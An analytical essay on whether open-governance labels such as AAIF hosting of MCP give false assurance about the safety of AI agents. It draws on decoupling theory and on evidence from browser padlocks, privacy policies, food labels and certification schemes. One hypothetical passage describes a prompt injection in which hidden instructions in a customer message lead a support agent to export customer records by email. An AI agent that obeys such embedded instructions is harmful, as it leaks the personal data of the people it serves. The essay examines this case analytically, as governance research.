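A signal, in economics, is a visible action that carries information because it is easier for those who have some hidden quality than for those who lack it. For example, inviting outside testers and publishing whatever they find signals that a firm is careful if a careless firm would expect embarrassing results and decline. In decoupling, by contrast, an organization takes the visible action without having the quality it suggests. An open-governance label may well signal that a project will last, since a company that plans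 to drop a project next year has little reason to hand over its trademark and find outside contributors. The label would signal security only if hosting were harder or more expensive for insecure projects to get, and the AAIF's published criteria give little reason to think it is.

### Three places where a gap could open

Any gap at the AAIF would be between the aim in its launch announcement, to advance agentic AI "safely and consistently", and its admission criteria, which concern adoption, community and commitment. There is no public sign that its technical committee ignores those criteria, which would be policy-practice decoupling. Whether there is means-ends decoupling depends on whether the criteria are meant to find durable projects or secure ones.

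Meyer and Rowan's 1977 theory mostly described single organisations, whose managers could look more closely if they chose to. With a specification, one group writes the rules and others do the work. MCP's maintainers publish the specification but neither employ nor routinely inspect the thousands of other people who write servers. No manager oversees both groups, so if a server's author skips a check that the specification requires, the omission may go unnoticed until a buyer or an attacker tests for it. Applying the theory to specifications stretches it, but the lack of shared oversight makes gaps between rules and practice more likely.

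An adopter's practice can also depart from its own policy. A bank may require its security team to review all third-party software while its developers connect agents to servers the team has not reviewed. This case matches the original theory most closely. A gap here probably also does the most harm, because the adopter supplies most of the controls that limit damage.

### Two hard cases

A hypothetical gateway project meets every requirement of the AAIF's Growth stage, including production use by two unrelated companies. By default, the gateway accepts commands from any computer on the same network without a password. Both companies followed the manual's instruction to set one, so neither has had any trouble. A third company sees the Growth label, installs the gateway and leaves the default in place.

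By the AAIF's current criteria, this is a case of narrow scope. The project has broken no governance rule, so there is no policy-practice gap. The rules haven't failed either, if their purpose was to find a project with real users and more than one employer behind it. The same default in a Graduated CNCF project would look much more like means-ends decoupling, because the CNCF presents that stage to adopters as a sign of security.

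Suppose an adopter follows the MCP specification exactly. Its support agent logs in to the customer database correctly over an encrypted connection, and the server checks its permissions. Then a customer's message arrives with hidden instructions to export the last hundred customer records and attach them to the reply. The agent follows them, and every request it makes is valid because it has permission to read those records and send email.

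The company followed the rules and suffered the harm anyway. This may be means-ends decoupling if the company adopted the specification to keep its agent safe. But the maintainers describe MCP as one layer among several, so from their perspective the attack is largely outside the specification's scope.

A single incident can't settle whether there is means-ends decoupling. Suppose 6 percent of companies that follow the specification have a serious incident in a given year, against 10 percent of otherwise similar companies that don't. The specification would be preventing a good deal of harm, even though some compliant companies would still have incidents. Showing means-ends decoupling requires comparing rates like these and finding little or no difference between the two groups.

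### A promise nobody made

The AAIF could fairly object that it never promised to certify safety, so it has no commitment that its practice could fail to match. This is mostly right as a defence of the foundation, because using a hopeful adjective in a press release doesn't amount to adopting a policy.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, make a more general version of the objection. Replying to Wijen, they argue that means-ends gaps shouldn't count as decoupling. Policy-practice decoupling concerns legitimacy, because an organisation that only appears to follow a policy loses legitimacy once observers check. In a means-ends gap, people follow the policy but it doesn't work, and fixing it is a technical matter. They add that ends aren't fixed, since people often discover their goals by noticing what their means allow. On this view,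 poor security in a hosted project is a technical problem and doesn't count as decoupling.

Their distinction is useful even to someone who keeps Bromley and Powell's vocabulary, because the two problems need different remedies. Spot checks would help a bank whose developers skip the security review, but not one whose developers complete every review using a procedure that can't detect a malicious server.

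A good reply to this objection is that the gap can arise in the audience. The outsiders in Meyer and Rowan's account accept credentials at face value, and they can do so even if the issuer hasn't overstated anything. Suppose a bank's purchasing form asks how the security team assessed each outside component, and an analyst writes only "Linux Foundation project". The foundation promised nothing, but the bank has a policy of assessing components, and its analyst relied on the foundation's name instead. This is policy-practice decoupling in the original sense, and the label helps it go unnoticed.

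A drawback of this reply is that it moves the failure from the foundation to the adopter. It also depends on the conjecture that analysts fill in forms this way. And it must address a question that Haack and Schoeneborn take from Tolbert and Zucker, which is whether a structure can keep its symbolic power once people widely know that it has almost no effect on behaviour. If every adopter had read the MCP Registry's warnings and remembered them, the label could hardly mislead anyone about the servers listed there. The worry therefore applies only to adopters who haven't read the warnings or don't have them in mind when they decide.

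### When an empty commitment becomes a real one

Gaps between policy and practice sometimes close, which researchers call recoupling. Haack and Schoeneborn regard decoupling as a phase organisations can pass through, and cite several works in support, including Tilcsik's 2010 study of a post-communist government agency, *From Ritual to Reality*. In the sequence they describe, a company adopts a social or environmental policy and implements it poorly. Critics expose this or begin to suspect it. Managers respond by publicly promising to do better, which researchers call "aspirational talk". This promise leaves them "morally entrapped", because critics can now hold them to it. Over time, staff work out what the policy means for their jobs and begin to follow it.

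Similarly, Meyer and Rowan had written that people who help keep up a ceremonial front also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage".

This is a reason to be less pessimistic about the AAIF's looser language. A customer can quote "safely and consistently" back to the foundation and ask when it will pay for security audits. Critics can already hold the foundation to Surtani's promise of yearly project figures, although those figures have little to do with security.

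But moral entrapment requires critics. If adopters take the label at face value, as assumed in the reply about the audience, few will ask for audits. The more the label reassures people, the less pressure the foundation will face to justify it. A serious public incident could change this quickly. Case studies also can't establish how often empty commitments turn into real ones, because policies that stay empty are less interesting to write about.

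### The same ideas in AI governance

Two papers from 2026 apply this reasoning to AI, and both are purely theoretical. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposes that growing regulatory pressure can leave companies with more AI governance on paper and less control over their systems. One proposed mechanism, "symbolic governance expansion", draws directly on Meyer and Rowan. Under it, companies set up ethics committees that lack a veto and adopt principles that nobody enforces, so outsiders see more governance while deployment decisions go on as before. In another mechanism, companies depend on outside vendors and remain accountable for systems that the vendors can change.

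Frimpong calls the propositions exploratory. They also concern regulation, whereas companies adopt MCP voluntarily. A researcher could start testing them by asking companies how many AI oversight bodies they have and timing how long each company takes to shut down a misbehaving agent.

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer that uses it. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit, *t*, and how much effort to put into reducing harm, *e*. The deployer buys only if *t* reaches a required minimum, and then chooses how closely to monitor the system, *m*. The probability of harm is θ − *e*, where θ is the initial risk. The probability that usable evidence of harm emerges is 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*), where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring help. If such evidence emerges, a regulator can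 penalise the vendor, and the deployer can recover a share δ/(1 + *s*) of its loss, where δ is the share it could recover if switching vendors cost nothing and *s* is the cost of switching.

In this model, the vendor always sets auditability at the minimum, because anything more costs money and makes penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance" if the vendor also does less to reduce harm than would be best for society. High switching costs make this worse because a deployer that can't credibly threaten to leave recovers little, so it monitors less. Less monitoring produces less evidence, which gives the vendor less reason to reduce harm.

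Their worked example starts with a 60 percent risk of harm, which the vendor could ideally reduce to zero:

| Setting | Deployer's monitoring (*m*) | Vendor's harm reduction (*e*) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching costs, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low switching costs and strong audit rights | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0% |

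The percentages are only illustrative, since Burnat and Davidson set most of the model's other quantities to 1 for convenience. But the second row suggests a benefit of open standards that decoupling theory overlooks. If a shared protocol makes it easier to change vendors, it could make agents safer even though nobody has checked the protocol's security. But even with switching costs of zero, the equations leave a risk of about 21 percent, which takes independent audits to remove.

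Burnat and Davidson cite field evidence from Wang and colleagues (2025), who documented widespread partial compliance with the voluntary commitments that frontier AI companies made to the White House. This shows a gap between commitment and practice in AI, but the evidence concerns the companies that made the promises, not the adopters who might rely on them.

Nobody in the model is mistaken. The deployer sees exactly how much the vendor has done to reduce harm, and it monitors little because the evidence it gathered would win it little compensation. So if researchers find a company running agents on a hosted standard with almost no monitoring, the logo may have misled the company, or the company may have understood the risk and decided that monitoring wasn't worth the money. Only the first case would be false assurance, and researchers would need evidence of what the company believed to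 tell the two apart.

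## How a true statement about governance becomes a false belief about safety

The second premise in the argument about open-governance labels is that adopters take foundation hosting as evidence of safety. Whether a logo misled a company depends on what people there believed, and no known study has asked them. The nearest evidence comes from other labels that are accurate but easy to misread: the padlock in a web browser, the words "privacy policy", ethical claims on food, and the badges that developers display with their code.

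### Three routes to the same mistake

The simplest way to form a false belief about safety is through a scope error, a misunderstanding of what a label covers. For example, an engineer might wrongly believe that the AAIF reviews the code of every project it hosts.

An engineer who knows that the foundation holds trademarks and runs committees can still become too confident about safety through the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality improve judgements of others. The governance arrangement seems responsible to her, so she assumes the people behind it are likely to be responsible about passwords too. This is harder to correct than a scope error, because she doesn't believe anything false about what the foundation does.

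She may also assume that one of the AAIF's more than 300 members, which include large banks, has already checked the code, though members don't necessarily use every project. The assumption is often sensible. If fifty companies use a tool and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reviewing it properly, the chance that at least one of them does is about 92 percent. But if each company leaves the job to the others and its own chance drops to 0.5 percent, the chance that any of them reviews it drops to about 22 percent. The assumption therefore becomes less accurate as more people rely on it. A company that does review a tool may also look only at the features it uses, and has no duty to publish what it finds.

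### How far the label should move a careful reader

Some extra confidence may be perfectly rational. Suppose that 30 percent of agent projects have adequate security defaults, such as refusing all commands until someone sets a password. Half of these projects carry a foundation label. So do 40 percent of the projects with inadequate defaults, which is slightly fewer, perhaps because careful maintainers put up with paperwork more readily. All of these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a labelled project has adequate defaults:

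(0.50 × 0.30) / (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70) ≈ 0.35

Another reader takes the label for a security test, which 90 percent of adequate projects pass and only 20 percent of inadequate ones do. She starts from the same 30 percent and uses the same formula:

(0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.66

The label justifies a rise from 30 to 35 percent. The remaining 31 points of her increase are false assurance. Her only mistake is that she overestimated how strongly the label separates good projects from bad ones. She was right to take the label into account, and her arithmetic is correct.

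The same mistake makes her too suspicious of projects without a label:

| How the reader understands the label | Chance of adequate defaults with the label | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly (50% of adequate projects have it, 40% of inadequate ones) | 35% | 26% |
| As a security test (90% and 20%) | 66% | 5% |

An adopter who reasons this way might reject a well-secured project simply because no foundation hosts it.

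The size of the error depends on the first premise, that the label carries little information about security. If 70 percent of adequate projects and 30 percent of inadequate ones had the label, the correct estimate would be 50 percent, and the same reader would be off by 16 points instead of 31. Her estimate might be roughly right for the CNCF's Graduated stage, which requires an outside security review.

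### The browser padlock

For decades, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. The padlock meant that the connection was secure. It didn't show who ran the site, so a fake shop could have one too.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, tested what people made of it. The three researchers, all at Google, showed 1,880 American users of the Chrome browser a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. They randomly varied the icon beside the address: a padlock, a "tune" icon that looks like a pair of sliders, or nothing. At the end they asked everyone what a padlock meant. Only 11 percent chose connection security and nothing else. Another 59 percent chose it along with other promises, for example that the site would respect their privacy, and 30 percent didn't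 choose it at all.

The icon also affected what people said they would do. With the padlock, 74 percent said they would probably have continued with their order, compared with 53 percent with the tune icon and 50 percent with no icon. The researchers assigned the icons at random, so they can attribute the difference to the padlock.

That difference isn't all error, since an encrypted connection is a decent reason to prefer one shop over another. A comparison of people who mentioned the padlock when they explained their judgement is a better guide to the error. Among them, 88 percent of those who misunderstood the padlock found the shop trustworthy, against 75 percent of those who understood it. Misunderstanding might therefore account for about 13 points, although people who misunderstand padlocks probably differ in other ways too.

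Only 17 percent of the people who noticed that the padlock was missing would have continued, a reaction much like that of the mistaken reader in the Bayesian example to an unlabelled project. But even when the padlock was visible, only 44 percent mentioned it, and most participants judged the shop by its look and content. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that people think about the padlock less in real browsing than in a survey that asks them about trust.

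People also seem unaware that they have misunderstood. In a survey described by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 63 percent of 463 respondents said they knew, or thought they knew, what the padlock meant, but only 7 percent gave the right answer.

Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that it would replace Chrome's padlock with a tune icon that September. The announcement, which 9to5Google's *Chrome replacing HTTPS lock icon as part of Material You redesign* (2023) quotes at length, gave two main reasons: people misunderstood the padlock, and it no longer did much to distinguish sites. Over 95 percent of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, and so did "nearly all phishing sites". If nearly every honest site and nearly every fraudulent one has a padlock, seeing it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a site is honest. Google chose the tune icon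 partly because it doesn't suggest that a site is trustworthy.

The padlock was more informative when HTTPS was rare. An AAIF label could likewise become less informative as the foundation admits more projects at its Sandbox stage, while readers continue to treat it as they did before.

### "Privacy policy"

A privacy policy describes what a company does with people's data, which may include selling all of it. A site can post one without anyone's approval, whereas a privacy seal such as TRUSTe involves an outside certifier. Any reassurance from a privacy policy therefore comes from its name alone, which makes it a good comparison for words like "neutral" and "open governance".

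Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018), in *Persistent Misperceptions*, brought together six surveys of American internet users from 2003 to 2015. Each asked people to judge a statement about what a privacy policy guarantees. In three surveys, the statement was that the site can't share visitors' information without their permission. In two, it was the stricter claim that the site won't share the information with other sites or companies, and in one, that the company keeps everything it collects confidential. Between 54 and 73 percent of people wrongly agreed in each survey.

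These percentages leave out people who were unsure or didn't answer. The lowest figure comes from a survey by the Pew Research Center, which reports it as 52 percent because it counts the 3 percent who gave no answer. Leaving these people out affects the trend more. In the three surveys that mentioned permission, which had nearly identical wording, the share of wrong answers fell from 73 percent in 2009 to 65 percent in 2012 and 63 percent in 2015. As a share of everyone interviewed, the figures are about 62, 53 and 58 percent, which do not show a steady improvement. Reissman's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reports 56 percent in a later survey of more than 2,000 people. The public seems to have learned rather little about privacy policies in two decades of experience with them.

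Turow and colleagues also asked whether existing laws and company practices protect privacy reasonably well. In 2009, 62 percent of those who misread the label agreed, compared with 44 percent of those who read it correctly. The gap was slightly wider in 2012. False assurance would produce this pattern, since people who overrate the label would see less need for further protection. But this is only a correlation, and trusting people might give the optimistic answer to both questions without either belief causing the other.

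### Organic cookies and ethical chocolate

The padlock and privacy-policy studies mostly measure scope errors. Food experiments isolate the halo effect better because researchers can give people the correct facts and see whether a label still sways them.

University of Michigan's *Organic food misperceptions can sabotage diet and weight-loss* describes an experiment by Schuldt and Schwarz. Participants read nutrition information for Oreo cookies, which for some of them described the cookies as "made with organic flour and sugar". All participants read that the cookies had 160 calories per serving, but 38 percent of those who saw the organic version thought it had fewer calories than competing brands, compared with 12 percent of the others.

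Another experiment is closer to foundation hosting, because the label concerned how an organisation treats people. *The “Fair Trade” Effect* reports that participants judged chocolate to be lower in calories if its description included the words "fair trade". In a follow-up, describing the company as treating its workers well, with excellent wages and health care, had the same effect, but only among participants with strong ethical values about food. Governance has at least some possible connection with security, whereas wages have none with calories, so a similar inference about software would be easier to make and harder to recognise as a mistake.

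Halo effects are not universal, however. Besson, Durand and Zerhouni (2025), in *The Organic Halo Effect*, asked 198 French adults to rate twenty dishes, which were labelled organic for only one of two groups. Across all the dishes, the label had no detectable effect on calorie judgements. It lowered them only for high-calorie dishes such as cheese pizza, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. If the same pattern held for software, which is pure conjecture, a foundation's name would increase perceived safety most for the riskiest projects.

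### How people describe AAIF hosting

Some published descriptions of the AAIF are easy to misread even though they contain no false statement. One is *The Linux Foundation Launches the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), which WorkOS, a Silver member that sells authentication software, published the day after the launch. Under the heading "Enterprise Confidence Increases", the reason it gives is that important infrastructure won't vanish or change direction to suit one company. Two paragraphs later it turns to security, which it says members can now address "collaboratively rather than piecemeal". It ends with the hope that open governance will help put agents' security and identity layers on "solid foundations". A hurried reader might miss this shift from a present benefit to a future one and remember only that a foundation is involved and that confidence should go up.

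Trade journalists have also described hosting as a reduction in risk. "Neutral governance lowers integration risk for enterprise programs", according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*. When A2A joined in August 2026, AlgeriaTech called neutrality "the difference between building on bedrock and building on a vendor's roadmap" and advised companies to make support for MCP and A2A a purchasing requirement. Both outlets are referring to the risk of lock-in, which neutral governance does reduce. But AlgeriaTech's advice to buyers includes no security checks, so a purchasing form based on it would cover protocol support but not permissions or logging.

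Other writers distinguish governance from safety. NHIMG, a group that sells training in managing software and machine identities, wrote in June 2026 that the move to a neutral foundation "does not solve authentication, authorisation, or traceability". It says that before companies deploy agents more widely, they should demand a record of who made each request and whether the requester was allowed to make it. NHIMG profits if companies worry about identity, but its point is consistent with what MCP's own maintainers have said.

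A few quotations can't show how common either reading is. People who write about standards aren't a representative sample of buyers, and none of the writers quoted here reports what buyers believe.

### Are professionals harder to mislead?

Most of this evidence concerns shoppers and members of the public, while adopters of agent standards employ engineers. Engineers have more motive than shoppers to look past surface cues, because they have to deal with the broken software if they pick a bad component. They are also better able to do so, because they can read the code before choosing.

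The best evidence for this objection comes from field experiments in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026), in which the researchers tried to mislead developers by inflating packages' popularity figures. GitHub users can star a project, and many developers treat stars as a sign of quality. The researchers randomly chose 100 of 622 newly listed Python packages and asked people they knew to star them. For 25 of these, they also bought 50 stars each. The median package gained about 69 stars in the group with bought stars and 20 in the group without. The added stars had no detectable effect on downloads over the following months. In a second experiment, the researchers used a script to raise the median download count of some packages from about 20 to 100, and again found no detectable effect on later downloads.

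So developers don't simply follow any number that looks like popularity. But stars are a poor stand-in for a foundation's name. Vendors sell them for as little as ten cents, so developers have good reason to discount them. Nobody can buy AAIF hosting that way, which gives developers better grounds for trusting it but also more opportunity to trust it too much. Shen and colleagues warn that their experiments could not detect subtle effects and that more fake popularity might have worked.

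Developers do take some labels seriously. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) studied the badges that maintainers display on packages in npm, the main library of JavaScript code. In its survey, 88 percent of maintainers and 53 percent of occasional contributors agreed that the presence of badges in general indicates quality. Only 89 people replied. Of the contributors, 61 percent said badges didn't influence where they contributed, though some expected an unconscious influence.

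Developers' trust in badges was often justified. Across 294,941 packages, Trockman and colleagues found that badges reporting a test result, such as how much of the code the project's tests cover, were mostly reliable. Packages with these badges tended to have more tests and more up-to-date components. Badges that merely state something, such as "PRs welcome" (an invitation to contribute code), require no test and are less reliable. An AAIF stage also reflects an assessment by outsiders, but of the project's adoption, community and commitment. A developer who has learned to trust badges backed by a real assessment might trust a stage too, without asking what the assessment covered.

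Reading labels often doesn't reliably protect people either. Besson and colleagues expected frequent readers of nutrition information to be less susceptible to the organic label, as an earlier study had found, but in their data these readers were more susceptible. Understanding the particular label seems to help more than reading labels often. In the padlock study, people who knew what the icon meant were less impressed by it. In the privacy surveys, college graduates were right more often than people who had not gone beyond high school, though most graduates who gave a definite answer were still wrong.

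Engineers are probably much less prone to scope errors than the public, since many have worked with foundation projects and know what foundations do. There is less reason to think this experience protects them from the halo effect, or from assuming that someone else has checked, because neither depends on misunderstanding the foundation's job. Engineers also don't always make the decision, since in a company that follows AlgeriaTech's advice, the person who ticks the box for MCP support may work in purchasing.

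### Whether explanations help

If people misread a label because they lack information, giving them that information should help. *Halo Effect and Source Credibility in the Evaluation of Food Products* (Lanero, Vázquez and Sahelices-Pinto, 2021) tested this with 412 business students in Spain. About half heard a 15-minute talk on organic farming, certification and the different kinds of label. Two weeks later, all the students rated bananas with the European Union's organic logo and bananas with its mark for regional products, which certifies where food comes from, not whether it is organic.

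The talk did not significantly change how strongly students associated the regional mark with organic farming. Their quality ratings for the mark fell from 3.10 to 2.85 on a five-point scale. The talk raised the organic logo's credibility rating from 3.22 to 3.72. Lanero and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the shortcut "if it is certified by a third party, it is good". Learning more about certification may do little to weaken this shortcut.

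Participants could have forgotten a short talk after two weeks, so this is only weak evidence against a reminder at the moment of choice. But the delay resembles that of a developer who reads the MCP Registry's warnings weeks before picking a server. The Oreo experiment is a harder test because participants had the calorie count in front of them. Many still favoured the organic cookie, so a label's halo can persist even when the relevant fact is beside it.

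Accurate detail can even add to the reassurance. In the last part of the padlock study, participants saw the panel that Chrome opens when someone clicks the icon, with its message that the connection was secure. Among those who had noticed the missing padlock, the share who would continue with their order rose from 17 to 78 percent in the group with no icon, and from 21 to 78 percent in the group with the tune icon. The panel had no information about the shop's honesty. An accurate description of a vulnerability-reporting process on a project page might similarly reassure adopters about matters the process doesn't cover, though nobody has tested this.

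None of these experiments tested the most obvious remedy, which is to state bluntly, next to the label, what nobody has checked, so they don't show that disclaimers can't work. Still, the people who know the padlock and the privacy policy best have preferred to change the label itself. Google replaced its padlock icon, and Turow and colleagues proposed that American regulators reserve "privacy policy" for companies that don't share data without permission, and that other companies use a title such as "what we do with your information".

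The AAIF could do something similar by naming its entry stage "Sandbox, security not reviewed" wherever the stage appears. The label would correct a scope error when someone reads it, and it would make anyone who assumed the foundation had checked security think again. It might do little about the halo effect, since a reader could believe the label and still feel that a project associated with such respected names is probably safe.

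## What certification schemes show about labels and performance

A developer who thinks a foundation's project is probably safe may be right, because labels do track performance in some fields. Researchers have checked this where records exist of both the labels and the injuries, pollution or spam. Nearly all of this research concerns certification, in which an assessor declares that an organisation meets a standard. A foundation that hosts a project usually promises much less, so it helps to know why some certificates were informative and others weren't.

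Certified companies can outperform others because better companies are more likely to apply (selection) or because earning the certificate makes a company better. Suppose the average factory has ten injuries a year. If the factories that apply for a safety certificate already have only eight, and preparing for the audit reduces that to seven, then both selection and improvement make certified factories safer than average. But factories with thirteen injuries might apply because they badly need to look safe, which is adverse selection. The audit might reduce their injuries to eleven, but a buyer who prefers certified factories would still end up with more dangerous ones.

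### Privacy seals that went to worse websites

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009) checked whether the sites that bought them deserved trust in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. He used SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs that sites offered to look for spyware.

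By SiteAdvisor's measure, 5.4 percent of sites with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail such tests.

In Edelman's data, about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy sites, so a careful visitor should have taken the seal as a mild warning.

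TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves and on complaints from users. It revoked two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partner offers. A tester who gave the site an email address then received 485 messages a week at that address.

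That volume of mail didn't necessarily break TRUSTe's rules, which is the main weakness of the study as a test of the seal. Maxmoolah's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, and TRUSTe mostly required sites to disclose what they did with data. SiteAdvisor measured problems users care about, such as spam and spyware, whether or not the seal covered them. Some of Edelman's results may therefore reflect an accurate seal with a narrow scope, which users took for a general sign of good conduct. Edelman also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

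TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's results, because he compared sites with and without the seal and didn't measure what the certified sites would have been like without certification. Those sites could have improved and still been less trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

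The seal also seems to have become less informative over time. In January 1998, none of TRUSTe's 28 members was untrustworthy. The share rose to 1.8 percent of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is only approximate. He argues that reputable founding members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites then profited from it because some users learn slowly or not at all. The AAIF now also admits less established projects, but there is no evidence that they are less secure.

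A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. The average rate would have produced about seven, but the difference isn't statistically significant. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, though again not significantly. These results are weaker support for strict certification than his summary suggests.

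BBBOnLine's privacy seal also stayed small. It had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new applicants. BBBOnLine checked the roughly fifty thousand members of its Reliability seal less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members.

### What Responsible Care did for chemical plants

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

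King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the programme required members to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association had expelled no member for failing to comply, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

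King and Lenox tested the programme using official reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Large companies and well-known ones, which had the most to lose from the industry's poor reputation, were also more likely to be members.

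Members then improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that members did no better than non-members is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worse. Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have cited a real improvement at its own plants that the programme did not cause.

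*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, criticises this analysis on two grounds. First, companies might have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help, and a simple comparison would then make the programme look worse than it was. Second, the production figures used to estimate plant size were poor. A plant whose output had dropped by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

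Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed the selection problem by looking for factors that affect whether a company joins but don't directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but pollution at its plant in Louisiana shouldn't change as a direct result. (This fails if Dow's engineers use what they learned in New Jersey at the Louisiana plant.) The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's pollution intensity by 15.1 percent, in a period when pollution across all plants fell by about 4 percent a year. The draft found increases of 7 to 9 percent, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version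 found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

The same two economists found a different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The gap is too wide to rely on an exact figure, but both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents.

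The contrast may exist because an explosion stops production and injures a company's own staff, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so the company has its own motive to adopt practices that prevent explosions. If agent standards work the same way, adopters would be quicker to use features that prevent runaway bills than features that protect their customers' data. Both the explanation and its extension to agent standards are conjecture.

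### Adding outside auditors

Critics of Responsible Care, including King and Lenox, thought it needed informed outsiders to check on members. The association made third-party certification mandatory from 2005, which let researchers test whether certification helped.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit. If the programme had already prevented the easiest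 accidents by 2005, auditors may also have had less left to achieve.

The more worrying explanation is that the auditors may check procedures rather than pollution. The trade association is now called the American Chemistry Council, and its *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* describes the audits as confirming "successful implementation of its requirements". When King and Lenox studied the programme, those requirements did not set a level of emissions. If that was still true, an honest auditor could approve a plant that had every required procedure and polluted as much as before, which would be means-ends decoupling.

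The programme may have helped the industry's reputation, whatever its effect on pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. If membership reduced accidents, some of this protection was deserved, but a company whose emissions were getting worse could also benefit from it.

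### Standards for quality, the environment and safety

Some of the world's most common certificates cover management systems, which are the procedures, records and reviews an organisation uses to run some part of its work. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 covers the environment, and OHSAS 18001, which became the basis for ISO 45001, covered safety at work. An outside body audits the system, but none of these standards sets a maximum number of defects, spills or injuries.

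Companies vary in how seriously they take the standards they are certified to. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed Chinese firms certified to ISO 9000 standards and found that firms implemented the standard more thoroughly when their customers cared about it, monitored it and seemed likely to penalise neglect. The survey relied on managers' own accounts, so it may understate the neglect. Overall, the environmental performance of facilities with ISO 14001 certificates didn't differ significantly from that of uncertified facilities. Those that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, although they may have had better managers from the start. A customer who saw only the certificate couldn't tell which facilities had implemented the standard well.

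ISO 9001 looks better, at least as a sign of business performance. David Levine and Michael Toffel compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, and a company might seek the certificate because it already expects to grow. Still, the findings may be relevant to foundation labels, because the certificate was a much weaker sign of a company's safety, which the standard wasn't about, than of its survival.

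The strongest favourable evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Both reasons for trusting a certificate held here: workplaces that sought it already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and certification then reduced cases by an estimated 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 percent.

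The main weakness is that nobody assigned certificates at random. Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. But a new manager who cared about safety might have both applied for the certificate and fixed the machinery, and the improvement from the repairs would count as an effect of certification.

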